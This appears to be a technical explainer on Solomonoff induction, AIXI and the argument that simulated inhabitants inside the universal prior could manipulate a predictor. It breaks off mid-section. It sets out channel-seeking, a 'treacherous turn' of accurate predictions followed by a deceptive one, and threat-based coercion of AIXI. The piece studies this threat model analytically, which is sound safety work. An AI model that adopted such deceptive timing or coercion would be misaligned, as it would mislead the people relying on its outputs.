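# Solomonoff induction and AIXI: can the inhabitants of a simulated universe find its channels and manipulate the predictor?

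## How Solomonoff induction and AIXI work

Solomonoff induction is a mathematical theory of prediction that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. Given the beginning of a sequence, it assigns a probability to each possible continuation. It takes every computer program that could have produced the data so far, gives short programs more weight than long ones, and predicts what the weighted programs would print next. In 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter extended the method from predicting to acting in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. The result was AIXI, an idealised agent that chooses its actions by forecasting their consequences with the same kind of weighting. No computer can carry out either calculation exactly, and theorists use both as ideals against which to compare practical systems.

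Some of the programs in the weighting compute the history of an entire universe, and some of those universes may contain intelligent inhabitants. If the inhabitants of one universe worked out that a predictor elsewhere, called the target, was reading part of their world as a forecast, they might arrange that part to make the forecast serve their own goals. Whether this could happen depends on details of the formalism, in particular what a program can read and how much weight it loses when it predicts wrongly.

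### Programs and tapes

Both constructions run on a Turing machine, an abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on tapes. *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2011) describes the relevant variant, which has three tapes. The input tape is read-only and holds the program, a string of 0s and 1s. The output tape is write-only. The heads on these two tapes each move in only one direction. The machine does its calculations on the third tape, the work tape, where it can read and write while moving back and forth freely.

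The output head never moves back, so reading more of the program can lengthen the output but cannot change the bits already printed. Computer scientists call such a machine monotone for this reason. A program need not halt. One that prints the digits of π runs forever, and so may one that computes a universe moment by moment and prints a few facts about each moment. The state of that universe is stored on the work tape, and only those few facts are printed as output.

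A machine U is universal if it can imitate every other machine. For each machine T, there is a fixed string of bits, called a prefix. When U reads this prefix followed by any program, it prints exactly what T would print for that program alone. The prefix works like an interpreter that lets one programming language run code from another. U must be able to detect where the prefix stops and T's own program starts. In Leon Lang's *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity*, the prefix therefore begins with a row of 1s ending in a 0, which gives the number of digits in the length of T's description. The length comes next, followed by the description itself.

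With a universal machine in hand, one can measure how simple a string is. Its description length, or Kolmogorov complexity, is the number of bits in the shortest program that prints it:

$$K(x) := \min_p \{\ell(p) : U(p) = x\}$$

Here $\ell(p)$ is the length of the program $p$. A very short program can print a string of one million ones, but a string from a million coin flips almost certainly has no program much shorter than the string itself.

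### The universal prior

Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, derives Solomonoff's weighting from a plea of ignorance. Suppose that the world runs on some deterministic program of at most $l$ bits and that nobody knows which one. Pad every shorter program with arbitrary bits until it has length $l$, and treat all $2^l$ resulting strings as equally likely. The probability that the data begin with a string $x$ is then the share of these strings that make U print $x$ first. Now take a program $p$ that has already printed $x$ by the time U has read its $\ell(p)$ bits. It has $2^{l-\ell(p)}$ extensions to length $l$, and all of them print $x$ first, whatever the padding. Its share of the total is therefore $2^{l-\ell(p)}/2^l = 2^{-\ell(p)}$. The arbitrary length $l$ has dropped out, and adding up the shares gives the universal prior:

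$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

The asterisk means that the output begins with $x$ and may continue. The sum includes only minimal programs, those with no shorter beginning that already prints $x$, because otherwise the same program would be counted many times with different padding. Equivalently, $M(x)$ is the probability that U prints something starting with $x$ when fair coin flips fill its input tape. Short programs get more weight because each extra bit halves the chance that the coin flips produce a given program.

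Prediction is ordinary conditional probability. After the data $x$, the probability that the next bit is $b$ is

$$M(b \mid x) = \frac{M(xb)}{M(x)}$$

Every input that makes U print $x$ followed by $b$ also makes it print $x$, so the ratio is between 0 and 1. It is the fraction of the weight fitting the past that goes on to print $b$. The fractions for $b=0$ and $b=1$ can add up to slightly less than 1, because some inputs make U print $x$ and then nothing more. Mathematicians call a probability with this kind of shortfall a semimeasure. Lang compares the missing weight to the possibility that the universe ends at that moment.

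It can look odd that only deterministic programs appear in the sum, when so much real data seems to contain chance. Many presentations do start from probabilistic hypotheses. They take every rule $\nu$ that assigns probabilities to sequences and that a computer can at least approximate, give it weight $2^{-K(\nu)}$, and form the weighted average

$$\xi(x) = \sum_\nu 2^{-K(\nu)}\,\nu(x)$$

Hutter shows that this average agrees with $M(x)$ up to a constant factor. To see why, consider a 50-bit program that copies the rest of the input tape to the output tape. It prints a particular string of $n$ bits only if that string comes next on the input tape, so the program and string together take $50+n$ bits and have weight $2^{-50} \times 2^{-n}$. This equals the weight of a 50-bit hypothesis, "the data are fair coin flips", times the string's probability under that hypothesis. The sum over deterministic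 programs therefore already includes the probabilistic hypotheses, with the unread part of the input tape as the source of chance. Lang makes the agreement exact by weighting each rule by the probability that random bits on the tape begin with some encoding of it, instead of by $2^{-K(\nu)}$.

### Two programs that fit the same data

Suppose that two programs, A with 90 bits and B with 100 bits, have both printed everything observed so far, and ignore all other programs. Their weights are $2^{-90}$ and $2^{-100}$, a ratio of 1,024 to 1. Dividing each weight by their sum gives A a posterior weight of about 0.999 and B about 0.001.

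The ratio of A to B stays at 1,024 to 1 as long as both programs keep printing the correct bits, even for a million more bits, because the data rule out neither program. Both may come to hold a larger share of the total as programs that print wrong bits are eliminated, but their shares grow by the same factor.

If A outputs 0 next and B outputs 1, the predictor gives 0 a probability of 1,024/1,025. If the next observed bit is 0, B's output no longer begins with the data, so B drops out of the sum and the forecasts hardly change. If the observed bit is 1, A drops out instead, because a single wrong bit eliminates a deterministic program no matter how many earlier bits it got right. A held 99.9% of the weight, but B alone now determines every later prediction.

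A probabilistic hypothesis loses weight more gradually. If A had given each of the next bits a probability of one half while B predicted them all correctly with certainty, A's weight would have halved with every bit. Their weights would be equal after ten bits, and after another ten B would be ahead by 1,024 to 1.

The full sum also contains programs that follow A for a while and then do something else. Such a program has to encode when to switch, which lengthens it by roughly the number of bits in the shortest description of the switching time. For a sequence of $n$ ones, Hutter shows that the probability $M$ gives to a zero at the next step is $2^{-K(n)}$, up to a constant factor. Most numbers around a million take about twenty bits or more to describe, but $2^{20}$ takes far fewer, so $M$ puts more weight on a break in the pattern at step $2^{20}$ than at an unremarkable step nearby. Hutter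 admits that this looks odd, but adds that these spikes in probability cannot be too frequent or too large, since the probabilities of a break at all steps have a finite sum.

### The error bound

The main theorem about $M$ limits how badly it can predict. Log loss is the simplest way to measure errors. If the predictor gave probability $q$ to the bit that occurred, the loss at that step is $-\log_2 q$ bits. The loss is 0 if the predictor was certain of the right bit, 1 bit if it gave that bit a probability of one half, and 10 bits if it gave it a probability of 1/1,024.

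Let some program $p$ print the infinite sequence $x_1x_2x_3\ldots$ that the predictor is going to see. Then for every $n$,

$$\sum_{t=1}^{n} -\log_2 M(x_t \mid x_1\ldots x_{t-1}) \;=\; -\log_2 M(x_1\ldots x_n) \;\le\; \ell(p)$$

The equality holds because a sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product, and in the product of the ratios $M(x_1\ldots x_t)/M(x_1\ldots x_{t-1})$ each denominator cancels the numerator before it, leaving only $M(x_1\ldots x_n)$. The inequality holds because $M(x_1\ldots x_n)$ is a sum over programs, one of which is $p$ or some beginning of $p$. The sum is therefore at least $2^{-\ell(p)}$, and its negative logarithm is at most $\ell(p)$. This bound does not depend on $n$, so it holds for the whole infinite sequence, and it is tightest when $p$ is the shortest program that prints the sequence.

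Suppose someone always guesses the bit to which $M$ gives the higher probability. Each wrong guess adds at least 1 bit to $M$'s total log loss, because $M$ gave the true bit a probability of one half or less. If a 90-bit program generates the data, there can be at most 90 wrong guesses, however long the sequence runs. *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* extends the result that errors in deterministic environments are finite in number to sequences over any finite alphabet.

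In the example of A and B, while both programs fit the data, $M$ assigns the data a probability of $2^{-90}+2^{-100}$, which is a total loss of just under 90 bits. If B is right when the programs disagree, $M$ falls to $2^{-100}$ and the total loss rises to 100 bits, the length of B. The switch from A to B therefore adds about 10 bits of loss, which is the difference in length between the programs.

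Solomonoff proved a matching result for randomly generated data in 1978. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) states it for binary sequences drawn from an unknown computable probability distribution $\mu$. The error at each step is the squared difference between the universal predictor's probability for the next bit and the true probability. Averaged over the sequences that $\mu$ might produce and summed over all steps, this error is at most $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln 2 \cdot K(\mu)$ plus a constant. Because the sum is finite, the errors must shrink to zero, so the forecasts converge on the true probabilities. The only condition is that $\mu$ be computable, which *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) regards as a very weak assumption.

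These theorems are about predictions, not about which program produces the data. If two programs print the same sequence forever, no amount of data can tell them apart, and prediction doesn't require telling them apart. A large share of the weight could in principle be on programs that compute a quite different universe, as long as their output matches the data.

The bound also limits the total loss but not when the losses occur, and Hutter concedes in a 2007 paper that total bounds give no guarantee about the next observation. A sharper result from the same paper partly addresses this by bounding the errors still to come after $n$ observations in terms of $K(n)$ and the number of bits needed to describe $\mu$ to someone who already has the data. Hutter illustrates it with a sequence that repeats one picture with a description length of a million bits. The total bound allows up to about a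 million errors. After the first copy, almost nothing is left to describe, so the new bound allows only a small constant number of further errors. A late error is still possible if the true continuation departs from the pattern in a way that the earlier data did not reveal.

### What depends on the machine, and what no machine can compute

All of these numbers are relative to the choice of U. If V is another universal machine, some prefix of $c$ bits makes U imitate V, and every program for V has a counterpart for U that is $c$ bits longer. It follows that

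$$M_U(x) \ge 2^{-c}\, M_V(x)$$

for every string $x$, and the same holds in the other direction with a different constant. Description lengths shift by a limited amount, and so does the error bound. If $c$ is 200, a person who uses U can lose at most 200 bits more, over all time, than one who uses V. For a predictor with a terabyte of data that is negligible.

The choice of machine matters considerably when comparing the weights of two particular programs. The weights of A and B had a ratio of 1,024 to 1 because their lengths differed by 10 bits, and a different machine could easily reverse which is shorter. For any chosen computation, one can construct a universal machine that performs it with a one-bit program. The machine performs that computation whenever the input starts with 1, and when the input starts with 0, it runs the remaining bits as U would. Every program for U becomes only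 one bit longer. Hutter accepts that predictions for sequences shorter than a typical translating prefix can be arbitrary. He proposes placing all existing scientific knowledge before the data, so that the sequence is already long before the first real prediction. Any reasonable machine should then give similar predictions.

Even for a fixed machine, no algorithm computes $M$, but Lang describes a procedure that approaches it from below. The procedure runs all programs in parallel, a few steps of each in turn. Whenever a program $p$ has printed something that begins with $x$, the procedure adds $2^{-\ell(p)}$ to a running estimate and ignores all extensions of $p$ from then on. The estimate never decreases, and in the limit it reaches $M(x)$, but there is no way to tell how close it has come. A short program that has run for a billion steps without printing anything might print $x$ at the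 next step and add a large amount, or it might never print anything, and no general method can decide which.

The prediction $M(xb)/M(x)$ is even harder to approximate than $M(x)$. The estimates of the numerator and denominator both increase toward their true values, so their ratio can rise and fall many times before it settles. This matters for the attack because the inhabitants of a simulated universe live inside a computable process and are trying to anticipate an uncomputable one.

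### From prediction to action

AIXI interacts with its surroundings in cycles. In cycle $k$ the agent takes an action $a_k$, and the environment returns an observation $o_k$, such as a camera image, and a numerical reward $r_k$. A hypothesis is now a program $q$ for an environment, which reads the agent's actions and prints observations and rewards. Hutter pictures agent and environment as two Turing machines that share two tapes. The agent writes its actions on one tape for the environment to read, and the environment writes its output on the other for the agent to read. The environment has to print $r_k$ and $o_k$ after reading $a_k$ and before the agent chooses $a_{k+1}$. Each machine also has its own work tape, and Hutter stresses that these are "mutually inaccessible".

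Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the whole agent in one line:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)=o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum is the universal prior with actions added. It adds up the weights $2^{-\ell(q)}$ of all environment programs that would return the observations and rewards $o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m$ if the agent performed the actions $a_1\ldots a_m$. Part of that history has already happened, and programs that would not have returned the past observations and rewards contribute nothing. AIXI learns only by eliminating these programs. The mixture is conditioned on the agent's actions and assigns probabilities only to what the environment returns.

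The square brackets contain the total reward from the current cycle to the last one, $m$, when the agent's lifetime ends. Each sum to their left averages over what the environment might return, and each maximum picks the best action, assuming the agent will keep choosing well afterwards. The sums and maxima alternate because the agent will see the result of each action before choosing the next, much as a chess player plans a different reply to each possible move. The $\arg\max$ at the front selects the action with the highest expected total reward.

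Suppose the two programs from before are now environments of 90 and 100 bits, and both have fitted the history up to the final cycle. In the 90-bit environment, going left earns a reward of 1 and going right earns nothing. In the 100-bit environment, left earns nothing and right earns 2,000. The formula scores left at $1 \times 2^{-90}$ and right at $2{,}000 \times 2^{-100}$, which is about $1.95 \times 2^{-90}$, so AIXI goes right, even though it is almost certain to get nothing. A predictor's output follows most of the weight, but an agent multiplies weights by stakes, so a hypothesis with a thousandth of the weight can decide what the agent does if the stakes are high enough. Hutter's assumption that rewards have an upper limit restricts this effect but doesn't remove it.

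AIXI's guarantees are also weaker. In the 2003 paper, Hutter states that nothing like the loss bounds for prediction can hold for an active agent. A predictor can recover from an error because its forecasts don't affect the data it sees, but an agent that walks off a cliff can't learn from the mistake. Hutter does prove that no other agent does at least as well as AIXI in every environment and better in at least one.

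AIXI is uncomputable both because its prior is and because of how it chooses actions. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that a computer can approximate the universal mixture of environments from below but cannot do the same for the agent. Choosing the best action means comparing expected total rewards, and when the accuracy of the estimates is unknown, the result can change at any time as they improve. Cruder versions of AIXI can run on a computer. Hutter reports that one of them, MC-AIXI-CTW, learned noughts and crosses, Pac-Man and a small version of poker by trial and error, without being told the rules.

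The separate work tapes make AIXI a Cartesian agent, meaning that it is outside its environment and interacts with it only through actions and observations. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains that the agent's policy is fixed in advance and nothing in the environment can overwrite it. The environment receives the agent's actions but has no access to the calculations that produce them.

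In Solomonoff induction, a program receives no data from the target at any point. Hutter's 2000 paper classes sequence prediction as the passive case, in which the system's output does not influence the environment. The program's output is compared with the target's observations outside the machine, and the result is never fed back, so the program runs exactly as it would if no comparison were made. The program may keep reading bits from its input tape forever, but those bits are part of the program and do not come from the target. Each one halves the program's weight. If such a program simulates a universe, the inhabitants can learn about the target only by reasoning.

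An AIXI environment program reads each action before it prints the next observation and reward. If the program simulates a universe and lets the actions affect it, the actions must enter that universe at some location, called its input channel. The same program can then produce different histories of that universe for different series of actions.

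## How inhabitants of a simulated universe could change a prediction

### Reading bits out of a universe

A program can simulate a universe in full detail and still predict nothing, because the output tape stays blank until the program specifies what to print. A program that predicts by simulation therefore has three parts: laws of physics, initial conditions, and a read-out rule that picks out features of the simulated universe and turns them into output bits. Many writers call the read-out rule a bridge rule.

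The Game of Life, a toy universe that the mathematician John Conway devised in 1970, is a convenient example. Its space is an unbounded grid of square cells, each live or dead, and its time advances in ticks. At each tick, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are live, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. For example, a horizontal row of three live cells becomes a column at the next tick, because the two end cells, with only one live neighbour each, die and the cells directly above and below the centre come to life. One tick later, the column becomes a row again.

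With a read-out rule that prints 1 at every tick if the cell at the right-hand end of the original row is live, and 0 if it is dead, the program prints 101010 and so on. If the rule reads the centre cell instead, the same physics and initial conditions give 111111. A target that has observed 10101 can still use the program that reads the end cell, which predicts that the next bit is 0. The program that reads the centre cell is already ruled out, because it got the second bit wrong.

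Naming one cell near the starting pattern takes very few bits, but naming a particular camera on Earth takes many more. The AI researcher Paul Christiano used a camera as the example in a 2016 post, from which later versions of the manipulation argument derive. In the example, someone builds a camera in 2020, records its output as a string of bits, and uses the universal prior to predict what comes next. A program could get these bits by simulating our own universe, and the physics and initial conditions might have a short description. But the read-out rule has to single out one planet and one device on it, follow the device as the Earth turns and travels through space, and specify when the recording starts and which physical states count as 1 and which as 0. If the recording is on a hard disk, the bits are the magnetic directions of tiny patches on a moving piece of metal. The laws of physics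 have no terms for cameras or disks, so the rule must define them some other way. If there were $10^{22}$ planets and nothing made the Earth easy to pick out, naming the planet alone would take about 73 bits.

The shortest program of this kind is the honest hypothesis. It describes the target's own universe and sensor, and the read-out rule may take up much of its length. Christiano thought this leaves room for a shorter program that prints the same bits less directly.

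*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) compares programs that predict what a certain person will type. One simulates the person and the room, another the whole Earth, and another the whole universe from its beginning. The universe may well have simpler initial conditions than the room, and the universal prior does not penalise long running times, so the program that simulates the universe could be the shortest of the three. It still needs a complicated rule for finding the typist. A fourth program simulates a different universe, whose inhabitants have a reason to simulate ours, and prints what the typist does in their simulation.

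Xu uses an invented programming language, python^10, to show how such a seemingly absurd detour could save bits. Programmers in python^10 must type every letter of a command ten times, except for text inside quotation marks. Python has a command, exec, that runs quoted text as a program. The shortest way to write almost any long program in python^10 is therefore to type exec with its letters repeated and put normal Python between the quotation marks. If python^10 had security features that Python lacks, nearly all of its shortest programs would bypass them. A universe with intelligent inhabitants could be a similar shortcut, because the program has to specify only the universe and a simple read-out rule, and the inhabitants find the typist.

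### Christiano's argument step by step

Christiano's argument begins with the claim that simple physics can produce agents. He thinks a Turing machine with two to four states can probably implement a universe rich enough for life, but this is a guess, and he doesn't give an example of such a machine. A Turing machine's states are its internal settings. The current state and the symbol under the head determine what the machine writes, which way the head moves, and which state comes next. The instruction table for a machine with four states, two symbols and one tape has eight entries with sixteen options each, so it takes 32 bits to specify.

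The program only has to describe the physics of its universe, not the agents in it. If the physics allows evolution, agents appear after enough time, and Solomonoff induction doesn't penalize a program for running longer. Christiano adds that living things which pursue goals tend to expand, so they may control most of a hospitable universe late in its history.

Over a very long period, some of these civilisations learn the laws and initial conditions of their universe completely. They also study the formal languages that could describe it, and find that some allow a very short description. In a later retelling, Christiano imagines a civilisation that discovers its entire physics is a Turing machine with 22 states. Its members see nothing profound in Turing machines, which they regard as a product of how computer science happens to develop. They therefore treat the discovery as a clue, though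 not proof, that someone elsewhere would consider their universe when reasoning about a universal prior.

From this they infer that their behaviour can affect predictions made with that prior. Every short program that contains their universe and prints something about it contributes to somebody's forecasts, and what it prints may depend on what they do. They may also have a reason to influence those forecasts. Xu gives the deliberately contrived example of a civilisation that asks a universal predictor which program to write and run next. Whoever controlled the forecast could get that civilisation to run a program of their own, and might use it to recreate themselves in that universe.

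The inhabitants next have to guess the read-out rule, so they list the ways someone might extract bits from their universe and rank them by simplicity. In a cellular universe that starts with a single live cell, reading that same cell is an obvious candidate, and Xu notes that printing a cell's value directly is simpler than printing its opposite. As an example of control, Xu imagines a program that simulates our universe and prints a bit every hour from the year 2100: 1 if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon and 0 otherwise. Such a program is long and has little weight, but people could choose its output by moving iron. A civilisation would look for channels with shorter descriptions that it can still control. It could use several at once, and if two required conflicting actions, it could choose between them at random, in proportion to their probabilities.

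Many simple channels are useless because they open too early. A rule that prints a cell's state from the first tick will have printed an enormous number of bits before anyone is alive to influence them, and a mismatch with the target's data will almost certainly have eliminated the program by then. Xu answers that the rule can begin late without making the program much longer, since a huge number such as $10^{100}$ has a short description. The rule might also wait for a trigger, a pattern that the physics would practically never produce unaided, and start printing when the inhabitants build it, which would let them prepare for as long as they liked. Xu also reports Christiano's point that a late start doesn't particularly disadvantage the attackers, because the honest hypothesis must also include the time when the camera begins recording.

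In Solomonoff induction, the inhabitants receive no data from the target, so they have to guess which data to imitate. They simulate other universes, look for civilisations that would use a universal prior for important decisions, and work out what sequence each would feed to its predictor. Then they choose one of these sequences and print it. Different choices occur in different programs. If the simulated physics involves chance, each setting of the random bits on the input tape is a separate program. Of these programs, only those in which the inhabitants happened to choose the right sequence remain once the predictor has compared their output with the target's data.

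The cost of this lottery is easy to calculate. Let the physics, initial conditions and read-out rule take $a$ bits. Let $f$ be the fraction of the universe's possible histories in which the inhabitants attempt the scheme and control the channel that the program actually reads, and let them choose evenly among $N$ sequences. The programs that print any one of these sequences then have a combined weight of about

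$$2^{-a}\cdot\frac{f}{N}$$

which is the weight of a single program of $a+\log_2(1/f)+\log_2 N$ bits. Choosing from a list of a million sequences costs about 20 bits. If the civilisation attempts the scheme in only one history in a thousand, that costs another 10. Christiano relies on this arithmetic to argue that even an eccentric plan matters, because a small probability of adopting it subtracts only a few bits. In the retelling, the inhabitants deliberately act with a probability of only 1%, which saves nearly all of the expense to them and costs about 7 bits.

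The list can be short because it contains only sequences that somebody is using a universal prior to predict, and whose prediction matters. This narrowing is called the anthropic update. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* describes the original problem in Christiano's post as the fact that agents inside a program can make this update, but Solomonoff induction can't make it on its own. The inhabitants only have to distinguish the camera from other inputs to important universal predictors, whereas an ordinary program for the camera has to distinguish it from everything else in the universe.

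The inhabitants can narrow the list further by considering which universal machine each target uses. Description lengths depend on the machine, so a civilisation does best to concentrate on targets whose machine gives the civilisation's own universe a short description. Xu guesses that between one in a million and one in a billion universes would use a suitable machine, and that perhaps one decision in a thousand would be important enough to interest the inhabitants. By ignoring the rest, they can put correspondingly more weight on the sequences they care about.

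Christiano also has a more general argument that the data should favour the attackers. Call $q$ the distribution of the sequences fed to predictors that make important decisions, with the more important ones counting for more. If the inhabitants choose sequences according to $q$, then for any rival way $r$ of assigning probabilities,

$$\sum_x q(x)\,\log_2\frac{q(x)}{r(x)} \;\ge\; 0$$

The ratio $q(x)/r(x)$ is the factor by which the data $x$ multiply the attackers' weight relative to the rival's. Suppose there are only two sequences, A and B, which are equally common among important predictors. The inhabitants give each a probability of one half, while a rival gives A three quarters and B one quarter. The attackers' relative weight falls by a third if the data are A and doubles if they are B, so its logarithm rises by about 0.2 bits on average. The theorem concerns an average over all the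 places where such decisions occur, so the attackers can still lose weight relative to the rival at a particular target. It also assumes that they know $q$, which real inhabitants could at best estimate.

### The treacherous turn

So far the inhabitants have only produced correct predictions. Christiano supposes that some of them would go on doing so indefinitely, while others would at some point make a "treacherous turn" and output a false prediction to influence the target, even though they would lose weight they had earned.

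*Some problems with making induction benign* describes a use of induction in which people could act on a false prediction before anyone detected it. People give a predictor a sequence from a sensor whose next bits will come from a person who is about to think in a sealed room for a year. By asking for the continuation now, they get the person's conclusions a year early. If an attacker hypothesis and the honest hypothesis both fit the sequence so far, but the attacker hypothesis is 10 bits shorter, its inhabitants can print a message of their own and the predictor will give that message a probability of about 99.9%. The true bits rule out the attacker hypothesis when they arrive a year later, but by then people have already acted on the message.

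Xu argues that this program does not have to encode when to switch from correct predictions to deceptive ones. The program specifies a universe, and its inhabitants come up with the plan to predict well and deceive later. They also work out the best moment for the deception by studying the target's decisions. On this account, an attacker hypothesis can be shorter than one that always predicts correctly, even though its behaviour is harder to describe.

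A read-out rule may sample a cell at every tick, while the inhabitants need aeons to compute one prediction. Xu suggests that they could finish the calculation first, store the result, and broadcast it later at the required speed. If the physics made it impossible to control a channel at that speed, they would use the simplest channel they could control.

Christiano finds it plausible that programs with manipulating inhabitants have more than one part in a million, or one in a billion, of the prior's total weight, excluding programs that do nothing interesting. These shares correspond to about 20 and 30 bits. He also believes that such programs probably make up the largest part of the prior when someone uses it for a meaningful decision. These are guesses about the output of civilisations that nobody has simulated, and no calculation supports the figures.

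### Answering AIXI through an input channel

If the predictor is AIXI, its actions may reach the inhabitants through an input channel, so they may not have to choose a sequence blindly. One version of the argument, written with AIXI in mind, gives them a conditional strategy. They pick two spots in their universe with short descriptions, one to watch and one to write to. They simulate the target to work out what its actions would look like at the watched spot. If the incoming data match, they commit to writing back observations and rewards that are accurate except where changing them serves their purposes. Otherwise they carry on as usual.

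Most of the time, this requires little more than monitoring one place. The inhabitants also don't need a lottery over sequences, because they can adapt their answers to the actions that arrive. They don't even have to choose one target in advance. They could try to infer from the actions which universe is sending them, and then imitate that universe. This would work only for universes they had enough computing power to simulate.

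The inhabitants' influence over AIXI depends on how long the program that simulates their universe is compared with an honest program, whose predictions no one is manipulating. If the honest program is much shorter, their manipulation barely changes AIXI's probabilities. If their program is much shorter and both fit the past data, their output determines most of what AIXI expects, and they can make it expect disaster unless it does what they want.

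Such a threat works because AIXI compares what each program would print after different actions. For example, an attacker hypothesis of 90 bits and an honest hypothesis of 100 bits might both be consistent with everything observed so far. The attackers' program is 10 bits shorter, so it gets 1,024 times the weight. The honest program returns a total reward of 9 if the agent follows its own best plan, and 2 if it does what the attackers want. The inhabitants arrange for their program to return nothing if the agent follows its own plan, and the same rewards as the honest program, a total of 2, if it complies. In units of $2^{-100}$, the agent's own plan scores $9 + 1{,}024 \times 0 = 9$, while compliance scores $2 + 1{,}024 \times 2 = 2{,}050$, so AIXI complies and receives a reward of 2.

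After AIXI complies, nothing in the data contradicts the attackers, because the two programs differ only in what would have happened if it had refused. In Solomonoff induction, a false prediction eliminates a program as soon as the true bit arrives, but a program that makes a false threat against AIXI can survive for as long as the agent gives in. The inhabitants can carry out the threat without any power over the target's universe, since they need to control only what their own program would print.

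### What the argument requires

The reasoning also has a more general form that doesn't depend on evolution or alien civilisations. On the forum LessWrong, where much of the discussion took place, abramdemski's *Malign Prior Arguments* indexes variations on Christiano's argument. One of the earliest, Vlad Mikulik's 2018 clarification, reduces it to a premise and a conclusion. The premise is that, for some strings, a program that simulates a reasoner who decides to predict the string is shorter than the program we would naturally consider the string's source. The conclusion is that most of the prior weight of those strings then comes from the program with the reasoner.

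In this form, the reasoner can be a mind that the program specifies directly. With unlimited running time, it could search vast numbers of possible civilisations for one that it can influence. Mikulik's point would hold even if some reasoners promoted the true continuation of the data, because the string's weight would then come from their choices rather than from the process that produced the string. Mikulik claims this only for some strings, and doubts that reasoners dominate the prior as a whole. Xu likewise treats the argument as closer to a claim that one suitable universe exists than to a claim about all universes. That universe must be simple only in comparison with other programs that predict equally well.

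In *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, Cole Wyeth (2025) calls the universe containing the agent that uses the universal prior Predictoria. Adversaria is another simple computable universe, whose civilisation wants to influence Predictoria. Wyeth suggests that Adversaria's inhabitants might want this because they care about what happens in all computable universes. Wyeth came to give the argument some credence, but still has many reservations about it.

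For Adversaria to succeed, its physics and initial conditions must have a short description and must produce a civilisation that lasts long enough to understand them. Its inhabitants must care enough about events in a universe they can never visit to spend resources on influencing it. This could take an enormous amount of computation, as Xu acknowledges, and the inhabitants could use the same resources for other things they value. Xu replies that much of the work has to be done only once, so a civilisation that has done it can go on to influence many universes.

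The inhabitants also need an output channel that they can identify and control, and the program must start reading it only after they are ready. For the conditional strategy, they also need an input channel and some way to tell that its data come from outside. In either case, they must anticipate which sequences important predictors receive. As nostalgebraist points out in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, the universal prior is uncomputable, so beings inside a Turing machine can't use it, or simulate anyone else using it, in the strict sense. They must work with approximations.

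For the attack to work, the attacker hypotheses must have enough weight to compete with the honest hypothesis and with any other program that predicts the data without trying to manipulate the predictor. That weight must account for everything the attack needs, including the chance that the inhabitants try it and choose the right sequence. The bits these hypotheses output must also depend on the inhabitants' decisions in a sense that gives the inhabitants a reason to act, even though each program in the sum is deterministic once its input tape is fixed.

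Finally, somebody must base an important decision on the prior, or on reasoning about it. Mikulik doubts this condition most, since inhabitants who believe that nobody does so have little reason to spend resources on influencing the prior. The false prediction must also change the decision before the data show that it is false, and rival attackers must not cancel out one another's influence. Xu considers a hundred equally weighted universes with conflicting goals, where this might happen. If the inhabitants of each universe acted with a probability of 1%, usually at most a few universes would interfere at once, and each could expect about a hundredth of the gains. Because the universes can't communicate, their inhabitants would have to arrive at the same policy by reasoning alone.

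## Whether inhabitants can detect an input channel

The conditional strategy against AIXI starts when the inhabitants notice data entering their universe from outside. Discussions of the attack use "input" for three different things: the bits on the machine's input tape, AIXI's actions, and the observations the target has already made. Of these, the inhabitants could notice only the actions.

### Tape bits, actions and observations

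The bits on the input tape fix the laws, the initial conditions and the read-out rule. If the program keeps reading after that, the further bits supply its chance events. Wolpert (2024), in *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis*, describes adding a read-only tape of random bits as the standard way to make a deterministic Turing machine behave randomly. To the inhabitants, the tape bits are the starting state of their universe or chance events that no law predicts, and none of the bits come from the target.

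AIXI's actions do come from the target, on a tape that the agent and its environment share. Hutter points out that the environment can learn from these actions but need not.

One can test whether something is a signal by changing it while keeping the program and its tape fixed, and seeing whether the simulated history changes. If AIXI's fifth action is 1 instead of 0, a program that lets actions affect its universe produces a different history from then on. If a sequence predictor observes 0111 instead of 0110, it drops a program that prints 0110 from the sum, but that program still runs exactly as before, so nothing changes for the program's inhabitants.

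The target's observations can still reach the inhabitants indirectly, because AIXI chooses each action based on what it has observed. But AIXI's planning also runs each program on actions that AIXI never performs, and the simulated universe has a separate history for each series of actions. The inhabitants can't tell from the signal where the performed actions end and the considered ones begin. This doesn't weaken their threats, which concern actions that AIXI is only considering.

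### The "only initial conditions" objection

One objection to the conditional strategy is that simulated universes have no input channels, only initial conditions. This is correct for Solomonoff induction, because everything the program ever reads is part of the program. A random bit that it reads late is in effect an initial condition that the universe uses late.

Under Wolpert's definitions, data can arrive late at a computer without arriving late in the universe it simulates. Wolpert describes a universe's history by a function $g(t, w_0, n_0)$, where $t is the elapsed time, $n_0$ is the starting state of a computer in that universe, and $w_0$ is the starting state of everything else. The function takes no later input. In a variant that Wolpert calls free simulation, the simulating computer starts with a fixed program and reads in $w_0$ only once it is running. Someone watching the computer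 would see data arrive mid-run, but for the inhabitants those data have been there from the beginning. Wolpert's basic definition even lets simulators overwrite the program while it runs, as long as the computer ends up with the state that the simulated universe's own function gives.

AIXI's environment programs, however, take the actions as a separate argument, so the objection is wrong about them. It still has some force as a claim about what inhabitants can observe, because they live through a single history with a single series of actions. A longer program with those actions written into it and no input channel would produce the same history. The two programs differ only in what would have happened after other actions, which the inhabitants never see. No events in their physics are labeled as input either, so they have to infer a channel from the pattern of events.

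Part of the same objection is the claim that programs whose inhabitants could work out their situation have a tiny share of the total weight. This claim is about description length, and it could be true even if inhabitants could easily detect input channels.

### A visible input and a hidden one

A small model shows what the inhabitants would have to find. Let $s(t)$ be the complete state of a universe at tick $t$, and let $a(t)$ be the action that arrives at that tick. The universe develops according to an update rule $F$:

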